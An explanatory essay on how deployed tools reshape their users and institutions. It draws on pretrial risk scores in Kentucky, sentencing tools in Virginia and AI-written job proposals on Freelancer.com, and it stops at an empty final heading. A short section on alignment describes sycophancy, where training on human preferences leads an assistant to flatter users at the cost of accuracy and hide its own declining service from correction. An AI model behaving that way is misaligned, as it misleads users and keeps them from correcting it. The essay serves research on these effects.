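# The Ripple Effect Trap: How Deployed AI Changes Its Users and Institutions

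## What the ripple effect trap is

The ripple effect trap is the failure to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and embedded values of the social system it enters. Selbst, boyd and colleagues introduced the term in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), a criticism of their own field, fairness in machine learning. Researchers in the field usually defined fairness as a mathematical relation among a model, its inputs and its outputs, and left out the court or employer that would act on the result. Selbst and colleagues argued that fairness is a property of the whole sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work.

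The other four traps are the framing trap (modelling only part of the system in which fairness has to hold), the portability trap (moving a tool built for one social setting into another), the formalism trap (treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of a contested concept) and the solutionism trap (overlooking that the best answer may not involve technology).

The running example is the risk assessment, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or offend again. Without a score, a probation officer makes a recommendation based on observing the defendant, and the judge forms her own view. When a score is available, the judge sees it before she decides. She may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it because she doesn't want private companies to influence her courtroom. She may also use it differently in the first month than she does once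 scores have become routine. The score can also change what she considers her own expertise to be and how much power she has relative to others in the court.

Such responses can undo a promise about the software. Suppose a vendor guarantees that racial disparity will stay below some percentage if the court sorts defendants into low, medium and high risk at given thresholds. A judge who follows the score only some of the time has in effect moved the thresholds, and the guarantee no longer covers what happens to defendants. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, found at most modest effects on judges' decisions so far, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study of Virginia judges who used the scores less over time.

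Values can shift as well. When a tool puts a number on one goal, people may come to give that goal more weight than goals without numbers, without anyone deciding that they should. Selbst and colleagues illustrate this with sentencing. They count at least seven purposes of punishment: prevention, incapacitation, rehabilitation, deterrence, education, retribution and restoration. A score for dangerousness bears on incapacitation, which means confining a person so that he cannot offend. A judge who finds that score in every file has precise-looking evidence for one purpose and only impressions for the rest. Selbst and colleagues present this shift as a possibility, offer no data for it, and ask for research into when it occurs. It would be hard to establish, because a longer sentence might show that a judge now cares more about incapacitation, or only that she has learned something about the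 defendant.

### Three patterns from studies of technology

Designers cannot foresee every response to a tool, but social scientists have documented some that recur. One is what the computer scientist Rob Kling called reinforcement politics, in which existing groups use a new technology to defend or extend their power. For example, managers might buy software to monitor their staff. The main example in the 2019 paper comes from the sociologist Stephen Barley's 1986 study of two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban. Both had acquired CT scanners, machines that build cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Barley watched the radiologists and the technologists, who operate the machines, before the scanners came into use and for nearly nine months afterwards. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile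 and Repenning, 2004) describes his findings in detail.

At Suburban, two of the four technologists had worked with CT before, and for three weeks they and an experienced radiologist increasingly solved problems together. Then five radiologists without CT experience began to rotate through the unit. The technologists ended up discreetly teaching the doctors, who asked them what scans showed. The doctors became anxious and more and more hostile and withdrew to their office, and the technologists took over routine scanning decisions. At Urban, the technologists came from X-ray and other imaging work. The radiologists who knew CT gave them orders without reasons, contradicted those orders and took over the controls. The technologists could find no method in the orders, so they kept asking for directions. The radiologists took the questions as a sign that the technologists were not trying to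 learn, and tightened their control. The technologists gained some discretion later, when inexperienced radiologists rotated in at Urban too, but doctors kept more of their authority than at Suburban.

Selbst and colleagues call the two hospitals "otherwise identical", which overstates their similarity. Black and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to who knew more about the machine at each site. But the difference itself is in doubt. In *Same technology, different outcome?*, Hunter (2010) re-analysed Barley's data under other statistical assumptions, including a power curve instead of a straight line, and found no difference in the rates at which the departments handed decisions to technologists. Barley's descriptions of daily work do not depend on that calculation. At both hospitals, the scanner reopened the question of who decides. At Suburban, the lower-ranking group came out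 ahead, so "reinforcement" describes only some of the outcomes.

Another pattern is reactivity, in which people change their behaviour because a system measures, scores or assists them. American universities have supplied many examples since the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began to rank them in 1983. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes a college that offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 donation, because the share of alumni who give affects a school's position. Some schools encouraged faculty to take leave in spring, since the ranking counts students per teacher in the autumn. Others temporarily moved admitted students with low test scores into part-time or night programmes to look more selective.

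Tricks like these change the number but leave the education much the same. Other responses changed how the schools used their money and staff. Law schools shifted scholarship money from students in need to students with high test scores. Careers staff spent their days tracking down every graduate's employment status, which left less time for counselling students and contacting employers. Some felt torn between advising a student to wait for a better job and having one more employed graduate to report by the deadline. One dean told Espeland and Sauder that almost everything the school did now began with asking how it would affect the ranking. By then the schools had changed what they treated as important, so this was a value shift as well as a change in conduct. However, much of the evidence comes from interviews with administrators, who may have blamed the rankings for unpopular decisions.

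Selbst and colleagues add the examples of credit scores and publication counts, which people learn to game, and COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants. COMPAS drew partly on a questionnaire that asked how many of the defendant's friends had been arrested. A defendant can guess which answer looks bad. If enough defendants shade their answers, a model that relies on honest answers will produce wrong scores even though its code hasn't changed. Selbst and colleagues are conjecturing here, and they cite no evidence that defendants lied.

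Finally, people who had no part in designing a tool may use it for new purposes. The 2019 paper gives the hypothetical example of a place where everyone has agreed to use risk scores to keep fewer people in jail, until a local election brings in a government that uses the same scores to keep people in jail. The paper recommends that designers work through "what if" scenarios in which control of a tool changes.

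### The design test

Selbst and colleagues turn this into a test for designers. A technical solution may change its social context, but the change must be predictable, and the problem it solves must stay the same after its introduction. If a county adopts a risk score to hold fewer people before trial, and its judges come to treat dangerousness as the main issue in every hearing, the tool fails the test because the county now has a different problem from the one it bought the tool to solve. When designers can foresee that a tool will lead away from the goals it should serve, Selbst and colleagues want them to reconsider whether to build it.

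To apply the test, they recommend consulting someone who knows the domain and running pilot studies before full deployment to measure the tool's effects, such as whether judges follow its recommendations. Their remark about habit points to a weakness in pilot studies, because how a judge uses a score in her first months may be a poor guide to how she uses it in her fifth year.

A pilot can also miss effects because its scope is too narrow. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the effects of a job recommender can spread. Biased predictions lead the system to show some applicants fewer suitable vacancies. Those applicants press caseworkers for explanations, complaints take up the caseworkers' time, and employers reach fewer qualified people, which defeats the purpose of the system. A study that examined only the recommendations would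 detect the bias but miss the effects on caseworkers and employers.

### Alignment and its vocabulary

The 2019 paper dealt mostly with tools that score or classify people. In *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), Andrus, Dean and colleagues applied the earlier paper's five traps to AI safety, the field concerned with dangers from advanced AI. They judged that researchers in that field considered ripple effects only in a narrow, formal way.

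The central notion of that field is alignment, the fit between what an AI system does and the intentions, values or interests it should serve. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes misalignment as a system not doing what people intended, and notes that this can happen by accident when a designer specifies the task wrongly. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) treats testable alignment as relative to a specified target, and adopts the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of possible targets, which are instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A system can fit one target and miss another. For example, an assistant that writes a pupil's essay on request follows the instruction, and perhaps satisfies the preference, but works against the pupil's interest in learning to write.

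Before a developer offers such an assistant to the public, it runs a release evaluation, the tests and judgements it uses to decide whether the system is fit to deploy. The behaviour being tested comes partly from a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people prefer and serves as a reward in training. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A base model first learns from a large body of text. Human annotators then rank its outputs, and the preference model learns from the rankings. Developers train the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. All the leading laboratories use this technique, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to learning a representation of human values once and then optimising towards it as a fixed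 target. A preference model fixed in this way records what certain annotators preferred at a certain time.

The same training can produce sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Annotators who like agreement will rank agreeable replies higher, and the preference model will learn to do the same. Sycophancy can conceal ripple effects. A user would ordinarily notice that her assistant had begun to serve her badly, and correct it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a flattering assistant may make the problem look smaller than it is, so she never corrects it.

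### Misuse, side effects and distribution shift

Misuse requires a person who turns a deployed system to a harmful end, such as a fraudster who drafts his emails with an assistant, but a ripple effect can happen without such a person. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, includes an invented story about an email helper whose users feel supported by it in tricky social situations. Gradually a large part of the population grows anxious about writing to others and quick to take offence, though the company that made the helper intended none of this. Misuse and ripple effects can overlap when a new group takes over a tool. In the jail example, whether the newly elected government misuses the risk scores depends on who had the right to set their purpose.

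An ordinary side effect is an unintended harm that leaves people and institutions acting as they did before. For example, a traveller loses an hour because a chatbot gives a wrong departure time. But if travellers stop consulting timetables, and the railway then stops publishing them, both have changed how they act, and the next wrong answer will do more harm than the last.

Distribution shift is a change in a system's input data for reasons unrelated to the system. For example, a bank's loan model may go wrong in a recession because applicants' incomes have fallen. *Science and Technology Studies*, a teaching text on the five traps, contrasts this with applicants who fill in their forms dishonestly to try to get a better result from an automated system. The data changes in both cases. Retraining on recession data can restore the model's accuracy, but dishonest applicants can adapt again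 if they find out what the retrained model rewards.

Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for a more troublesome version, in which an AI system influences the preferences and values people will later use to judge it. New data cannot show whether such a system has gone wrong, because the standard has changed along with the behaviour.

### The argument in four steps

These ideas apply to AI assistants and to agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Deploying these systems changes users and institutions. Alignment is a relation between a system and those same users and institutions, and evaluation at release measures that relation before they have changed. The result may therefore become outdated, even if it was correct at release and nobody has altered the system since.

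Whether deployment changes people enough to matter is an empirical question, and the modest effects on judges are a reason not to assume the answer. Researchers need a baseline to settle it, either an earlier state or a comparison group. A separate objection challenges the claim that alignment is a relation to users. A developer could fix the target in advance, for example as a written list of permitted actions, and then no change in the users would affect whether the system counts as aligned. Großmann leans this way in a comparison with negligence law, where courts judge conduct by what was knowable at the time. The worry is that almost any harm could later pass for misalignment if eventual outcomes set the standard. This is a strong objection to calling a system misaligned from the start because of what happened later, but a weaker one to the claim that a verdict can become outdated. Even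 if a system still meets the target set in the year of its release, its current users have reason to ask whether it serves them.

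## Pretrial risk scores and Kentucky judges

Kentucky judges have had risk scores for defendants awaiting trial since the 1970s, and a 2011 law made them a mandatory part of bail decisions. The state kept records from before and after the law took effect, so researchers have a baseline for measuring how judges responded.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes the checklist that produced the score at the time. An officer of the state's pretrial service interviewed each defendant and added up points for the answers to yes-or-no questions. Most of the questions concerned criminal history, such as whether the person had failed to appear in court before or had another case pending. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer telephoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged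 offence, and passed on the risk level but not the points. The judge decided in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant.

The judge mainly had to decide whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, bail could be the full sum in cash, 10% of it, or a lien on property in which the defendant has equity worth twice the bail. State law allows money bail only as a way to bring people back to court and forbids using it to punish or detain them, but defendants who can't pay stay in jail.

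The 2011 law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider a defendant's risk level. It made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the default by giving a reason, and a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Kentucky's jail and prison population had grown for a decade and was straining the state budget. Reformers expected the scores to help judges identify whom they could safely release, and to make decisions more uniform across courtrooms. Albright cites a later estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm making the bail decisions itself could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime. Kentucky's algorithm only advised judges, and its advice was far more lenient than their past decisions. It recommended release without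 money for low and moderate scores, which covered about 90% of cases, whereas judges had been granting such release in only 32%. To match existing practice, the state would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. Choosing the cut-off was a policy decision, because risk scores alone could not determine how many people to release.

### How much changed, and for how long

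Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, published the first thorough evaluation, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, in 2018. She used records of more than one million criminal cases and an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in an outcome before and after a known date. She found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of people released from jail, and both changes eroded as judges returned to their earlier habits. The releases also led to more missed court dates and more pretrial crime.

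The Intercept (2020) reports that in the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared.

The usual figures for release from jail by any route come from Stevenson and Doleac (2018), a brief for the American Constitution Society. It reports that 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released before the law and 67% after it, and that full compliance would have added 37 points. Full compliance would have raised the rate to 100%, because a judge who always followed the default would have released every such defendant. The actual increase of 4 points was about a ninth of the possible 37. Stevenson's article supports the direction of the change, but its abstract reports only a small increase, so the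 percentages are best attributed to the brief. The brief also reports that the median judge granted release without money to 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, an unrelated figure that is easy to confuse with the 37 points.

The rate of release without money bail kept some of its gain into 2016, while the overall release rate, according to the brief, had fallen below its old level within a couple of years. The two rates can diverge because the overall rate also depends on how many defendants can afford the bail that judges set.

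Individual judges differed widely. Some granted release without money bail to more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, while others almost never did. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time.

Anything else that changed in 2011 could have affected the numbers in a before-and-after comparison. The slow decline is even harder to interpret because Kentucky replaced the checklist in 2013, and Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* mentions later legal changes that gave judges more leeway to disregard recommendations. Habit therefore probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

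### The same prediction with a new recommendation

Albright separated the law's effect from that of other events that year by using high-risk cases as a comparison group. The pretrial service calculated risk the same way from March 2011 until mid-2013, and judges could already hear the risk level before the law took effect in June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation, but not for high-risk defendants, who scored 14 or above. If judges had used the tool only for its predictions, the recommendation should have made no difference, since it added no information about the defendant.

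Across about 131,000 initial bail decisions, the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk cases. Albright then looked only at cases close to the cut-off. After the law, defendants scoring just below 14 were 13.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those scoring just above. A gap of 6.1 percentage points had existed before the law, because judges already treated "moderate" and "high" differently. Subtracting it leaves 7.6 percentage points as the effect of the recommendation, an increase of nearly half over the 16% rate among defendants who scored 14.

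Some judges may not have heard the risk levels until the law required them to in June 2011, so the levels may have given them new information. Albright estimates that officers and judges had discussed the levels in about 81% of cases before then, and correcting for this lowers the effect near the cut-off from 7.6 to 6.2 points. A second check uses people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a label that these people were low risk, yet their rate of release without money bail rose by 14 to 15 points, from 66%.

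To explain why a recommendation without new information would matter, Albright models the judge as weighing two expected costs. The judge sets money bail if

*p*(detained) × *c*(detained) < *p*(misconduct) × *c*(misconduct).

The left side is the chance that the defendant cannot pay, times how bad it is for the judge to keep someone in jail. The right side is the chance that a released defendant disappears or reoffends, times the blame the judge would then take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left side is 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the right side is 0.1 × 40 = 4. The right side is larger, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation from the legislature lets her share the blame, and its weight drops from 40 to 25, the right side falls to 2.5 and she releases the same defendant, even though the predicted risk is still 0.1.

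The results fit this account, but they also fit others, and Albright did not measure blame. Some judges may have complied because a statute now stated a default. Albright also discusses a model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which recommendations directly change decision-makers' preferences, which would be close to a value shift. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using bail records.

### Black and white defendants with the same score

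Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to be released this way. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap appears between defendants with identical scores. No consistent gap opened among defendants with scores above the cut-off, for whom there was no recommendation.

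Criminal Legal News quotes Stevenson as saying that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when he was Black. Albright's data suggest that such inconsistency by individual judges explains at most a small part of the racial difference. When the analysis allows the response to the reform to vary by judge, the difference shrinks by 75% and is no longer statistically significant, so most of it came from judges responding differently from one another. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, and the share of defendants who are Black ranges from under 5% in over half of Kentucky's counties to over 30% in a handful. Albright doesn't establish why these judges responded less, but lists their experience and how often their past releases had gone wrong among the possible reasons.

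This also resolves an apparent conflict with Stevenson, who found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional trends. Both studies trace the statewide difference largely to where people were arrested. Black defendants did not benefit from the recommendation in counties whose judges disregarded it. White defendants in those counties did not benefit either, but that did not make Black defendants any better off.

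### A fairness guarantee that fails in use

Equal recommendations can lead to unequal releases if judges follow them more often for one group than for another. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its software recommends release at the same rate for two groups, and in a test on 100 people from each group, it recommends release for 60 in each. Judges then follow those recommendations 90% of the time for the first group and 70% of the time for the second, and release nobody else. They release 54 people from the first group and 42 from the second, even though the software would pass the same test again.

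Biased judges could produce the Kentucky pattern, but so could differences between counties. Suppose 600 people in each group are recommended for release. Judges in one county follow 95% of these recommendations and judges in a second county follow 45%, regardless of the defendant's group. If 540 of the first group live in the first county and 60 in the second, judges release 513 and 27 of them, a total of 540. If the second group is split evenly, judges release 285 of 300 in the first county and 135 of 300 in the second, a total of 420. The release rates are 90% and 70%, the same as before, even though no judge has treated the two groups differently. Training judges to be impartial would not narrow this gap. To close it, the state would have to find out why judges in the second county distrust the recommendations.

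In Kentucky, the recommendations favored white defendants because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average. Albright calculates that if judges had always followed the recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points. An audit of the software alone could have detected the 3.3-point gap, but not the larger gap in judges' actual decisions.

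### Whether judges simply ignored the tool

A sceptic could argue that Kentucky judges ignored the tool, so it hasn't changed the system around it. People who followed the reform closely have described it similarly. Stevenson told the Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways", and Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, said that they were overriding the tool's findings. If that were all that happened, Kentucky would be an example of failed adoption rather than the ripple effect trap.

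In the first two years, however, judges did respond to the tool. Release without money rose by half, but only in the cases that the recommendation covered, and a new racial gap appeared. Neither change would have happened if judges had ignored the tool. Their response was uneven, and they seem to have been reacting to a change in who would answer for a mistake.

Interviews with judges elsewhere make that reading more plausible. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), the sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of them. Most hearings there opened with a statement that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges would begin with "despite the" score and then give a moral assessment of the case. One judge, given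 the pseudonym Judge Hall, admitted to citing the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. Another, Judge Brown, found the score most useful when he had rushed into court unprepared and could go straight to the number in the file.

These judges used the score routinely but kept their discretion. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score rested on a long criminal history. She also detained a low-scoring defendant charged with using a high-capacity magazine, a factor the tool did not consider. Both overrides look defensible, and neither would be possible if the court required judges to follow the score. But Esthappan also found that judges faced more pressure to detain than to release. A judge who releases someone with a high score risks a scandal if the person reoffends, while nobody holds a judge to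 account for detaining someone with a low score. Where that is so, the score adds risk only to lenient decisions.

Esthappan did not observe these courts before they had scores, so the interviews cannot show that the tools caused the behaviour. Before then, judges may have hidden behind prosecutors' recommendations in the same way. Judges' accounts of their own behaviour also call for some caution. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. That is hard to reconcile with the median Kentucky judge overruling the default two times in three, although the survey covered other courts and tools.

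The sceptic is right on one important point, that nothing here shows a shift in judges' values, such as caring more about dangerousness or less about the law's other purposes. The evidence shows changes in conduct and accountability, some of them temporary. The distinction hardly matters for the vendor's guarantee, though. In the invented example, the guarantee fails because judges ignore some recommendations, and it would fail in the same way if their values had changed.

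### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia is a better example for the sceptic. After lengthening sentences for violent offenders, its legislature worried about overcrowding and asked for a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk. The state adopted the tool everywhere in 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who would otherwise have faced prison or jail under the sentencing guidelines. The tool recommended some of them for diversion, which meant probation, community sanctions or, for those facing prison, a shorter stay in jail.

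Stevenson and Doleac report that full compliance would have raised the diversion rate by up to 25%. Instead, the rate fell from 34% to 33%, and the share of eligible offenders whom judges incarcerated rose from 81% to 82%. Here too, judges varied widely, with the strictest diverting about 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%. But judges may have differed just as much before they had the tool, so this variation alone doesn't show that the tool affected their decisions.

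Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges in Kentucky and Virginia passed up the advice their legislatures provided because of how judges keep their jobs. Kentucky's circuit judges stand for election, and Virginia's legislature reappoints the state's judges. People commonly believe that voters punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime but seldom notice an unnecessary detention. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and two successive governors championed reform, jail populations fell steeply after the state introduced risk assessment. The comparison is suggestive at best, because New Jersey overhauled its whole bail system at the same time.

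Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, point instead to the lack of rules. Other areas of law regulate in detail what an assessment must contain, how experts review it and what standard a higher court applies when reviewing its use, but criminal justice has no equivalent for risk scores. They recommend presenting the information to judges more clearly and structuring judges' decisions around agreed goals. That would reduce the variation between courtrooms, but also require a legislature to say how much risk it will accept from the people it wants judges to release, and to take the blame when one of them commits a crime.

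## Job applications written with AI

A tool can change how people make decisions even if they never use it. Kentucky's judges responded to a score that the state gave them, but employers may have to respond to writing assistants that only job applicants use. Employers have long treated a tailored cover letter as a sign of a good worker, and applicants can now produce one with AI in seconds.

The economist Michael Spence explained in the 1970s how such a sign can be informative. A costly signal is an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is harder for people who lack that quality. Suppose that a letter tailored to the job takes an able applicant one unit of effort and a weaker applicant four, and that the improved chance of getting the job is worth three units to either of them. The able applicant gains two units by writing and the weaker one would lose one, so only the able applicant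 writes. The employer can then identify the able applicant, even if the job involves no writing.

This depends on the difference between the two costs. If the letter cost each applicant 2, both would write one and the employer would learn nothing from the letters. An assistant that cuts both costs to 0.1 has the same result. Each applicant gains 2.9 while the employer rewards letters, so both write. Once she notices that both do, she has no reason to prefer an applicant who sends a tailored letter.

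### What employers paid for tailoring

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looks for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs, such as building a website, and workers reply with a written proposal and a price. The data cover about 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on some paid plans a tool that writes a proposal with one click from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who used it.

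To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compare proposals with job posts and award 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions. Five questions concern tailoring, such as whether the worker has read the details and understands the goal. The other four concern general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The score is

*s* = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring points + general points),

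which runs from 0 to 18. A proposal with 6 of the 10 tailoring points and 4 of the 8 general points scores about 10.3. If it is almost identical to another proposal by the same worker, it loses its tailoring points and scores 2.6. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

Before ChatGPT, workers asked for about $149 on average. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (about 3 points) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. From late March 2024, one standard deviation was worth only about $15. It also covered more points than before, so the effect of each point fell by almost two-thirds. The value of a one-standard-deviation advantage in reputation score rose from $28 to $46. The platform calculates this score mostly from past work and uses it to rank applications.

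Employers had good reason to discount tailoring. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application usually wrote a more tailored proposal, and hired workers with more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer were less tailored on average. In the later period, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star job, but time spent on the application predicted one as well as before. Employers could no longer judge that effort by how tailored a proposal was. They could still tell tailored proposals from generic ones, because tailoring scores had become more spread out, but they could learn little about the worker from the difference.

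This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed on the platform. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so employers may have read each one less carefully. Galdin and Silbert partly address this by focusing on applications that employers probably looked at, based on their clicks. The timing also suggests that AI played a role. A three-point advantage had raised a worker's chance of being hired by 30 to 40%. That figure began to fall after ChatGPT appeared and was down to about 10% after the platform launched its own tool.

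### A simulated market without proposals

Galdin and Silbert used a model of the market before ChatGPT to estimate whether more able workers lost jobs to less able ones, which the figures so far do not show. In the model, more able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, and employers infer ability from the result. The researchers then simulated the same market without proposals, so that employers could judge workers only by price and visible facts such as reputation and country. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

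Without proposals, workers compete harder on price, which puts abler workers at a disadvantage because they tend to need higher pay to take a job. Reputation and the other visible facts do little to correct this, since they account for only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. Average wages fell by 5% in the simulation. Workers bore most of the loss, while employers were about as well off as before because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

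Nobody has observed these shifts in actual hiring. The model estimates workers' ability from their prices and effort, without testing it directly. The 19% and 14% figures also describe an extreme case, because the simulation removes proposals entirely and does not let employers find new ways to test applicants. In 2024, real employers still gave proposals some weight.

### Gains for users and losses for the market

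The platform's tool seemed to help the people who had it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.5 million applications for programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. It compared how outcomes changed for workers whose membership plans included the tool with how they changed for workers whose plans did not. It measured tailoring more simply, by the overlap in distinctive words between the letter and the job post.

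Access to the tool raised the chance of a callback (the employer starting a private conversation) by 0.43 percentage points, from a base of 7.02%. Many workers with access didn't use the tool, so the estimated effect of using it is larger, at 3.56 points, or about half the base rate. However, Cui and colleagues describe the callback result as significant only at the 10% level, and the effect faded after two months. They suggest that employers may have learned to recognise the tool's letters. Their hiring estimates are too imprecise to show whether access helped.

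Over the same months, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and job offers by 79%, although workers had used the tool for only about 17% of applications. A model by Cui and colleagues could explain how so few applications had so large an effect. Employers who can't tell which letters came from the tool have to discount all good letters, including those that workers wrote unaided.

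An AI assistant can help each applicant who uses it and still make the market work less well, because applicants compete for a limited number of places. Suppose five able and five weaker applicants want a job, and the employer calls back five people, chosen at random from those who send a tailored letter. At first only the able applicants write, and all five get a callback. Then one weaker applicant starts using an assistant. Six people now compete for five callbacks, so his chance rises from zero to five in six, while each able applicant's chance falls from certainty to five in six. Once all ten send letters, everyone has an even chance, and the employer calls back an average of 2.5 able applicants instead of five. No applicant would do better by giving up the assistant, since the employer would pass over anyone without a letter.

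The employer makes five callbacks throughout, so counting callbacks would show no change. Similarly, Cui and colleagues found that the shares of jobs on Freelancer.com that led to an interview, a hire and a completed project stayed about the same. Because applicants compete, part of the measured callback advantage may come from callbacks that workers without the tool lost, which would not increase the total.

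The assistant can describe a worker's skills accurately, match them to the job and save her an hour, and a reviewer who checked its letters one at a time would find nothing to correct. The harm is an aggregate effect, which many interactions produce together and which may be invisible in each of them. This makes it hard to say who is responsible. The writing tool also fails the design test of Selbst and colleagues, because it changed the problem it was meant to solve. It helped workers who struggled to write the letters employers valued, and employers then valued those letters less.

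On the platform Galdin and Silbert studied, application letters written before ChatGPT seem to have given employers useful information without taking workers much time. Employers paid for tailoring and gave no measurable weight to general quality, which included English and tone. Workers spent about a minute and a half on the average application. These findings weaken the objection that the old practice deserved to go because it favoured people with fluent English and time to spare. Cui and colleagues lend the objection some support, since they found that workers who had written the most generic letters improved most with the AI tool.

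### When AI makes ability easier to see

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) argues that when AI makes application letters easier to write, they can become more or less informative, depending on who gets the larger boost from it. In the paper's model, the quality of an applicant's pitch is the sum of effort, expertise, the boost from AI and random noise. Suppose an expert's pitch would be worth 6 without AI and a non-expert's 4. If AI adds 1 to the expert's pitch and 3 to the non-expert's, both are worth 7 and the employer can't tell the applicants apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the non-expert's, the pitches are worth 9 and 5, and the gap doubles.

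In the model, an evaluator's average squared error is

(1 − *ρ*²) × *σ*²,

where *ρ* is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch, and *σ*² measures how much expertise varies. To illustrate the model, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* sets the variance of expertise and of noise at 1 and that of the AI boost at 2. The error without AI is then 0.5. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, the error rises to 0.75, because differences in how much AI helps people are a further source of noise. If the boost and expertise have a correlation of about 0.7, the error falls to 0.33. The break-even point is a correlation of about 0.44, so experts have to benefit by a clear margin before AI improves screening.

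Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 writers and 801 evaluators from Prolific, a platform that recruits paid participants for research. Some writers posed as job candidates and others as entrepreneurs seeking investment. Each wrote pitches in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none, first without ChatGPT and then with permission to use it. Evaluators with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. They knew whether the writer had access to ChatGPT.

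On average, access to ChatGPT made the pitches better and more alike, and evaluators' errors rose by 4 to 9%. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts who struggle with general English may still know the English terms of their field, and so can direct the assistant better than non-experts. They also mention an informal demonstration in which the science presenter Cleo Abram and a trained artist each made pictures with and without an image generator. About 3,000 people rated the results. The generator improved both people's work, but it improved the artist's more.

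In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast interview about the research, Benzell and Fradkin pressed Cowgill on the artificiality of the experiment. Fradkin doubted that real data science experts would take part for $12 an hour. He was willing to treat the work as a proof of concept but not to rely on the size of its effects. Cowgill replied that the theory requires only that some participants know more than others, and agreed that the results would not hold everywhere. He thinks AI often helps weaker candidates most because strong candidates already score near the maximum on many tests. Open-ended tasks, such as analysing a dataset, give experts more room to outperform others. That advantage may not last, and Cowgill conceded that AI may already solve problems in mathematics without expert guidance.

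### How employers have responded

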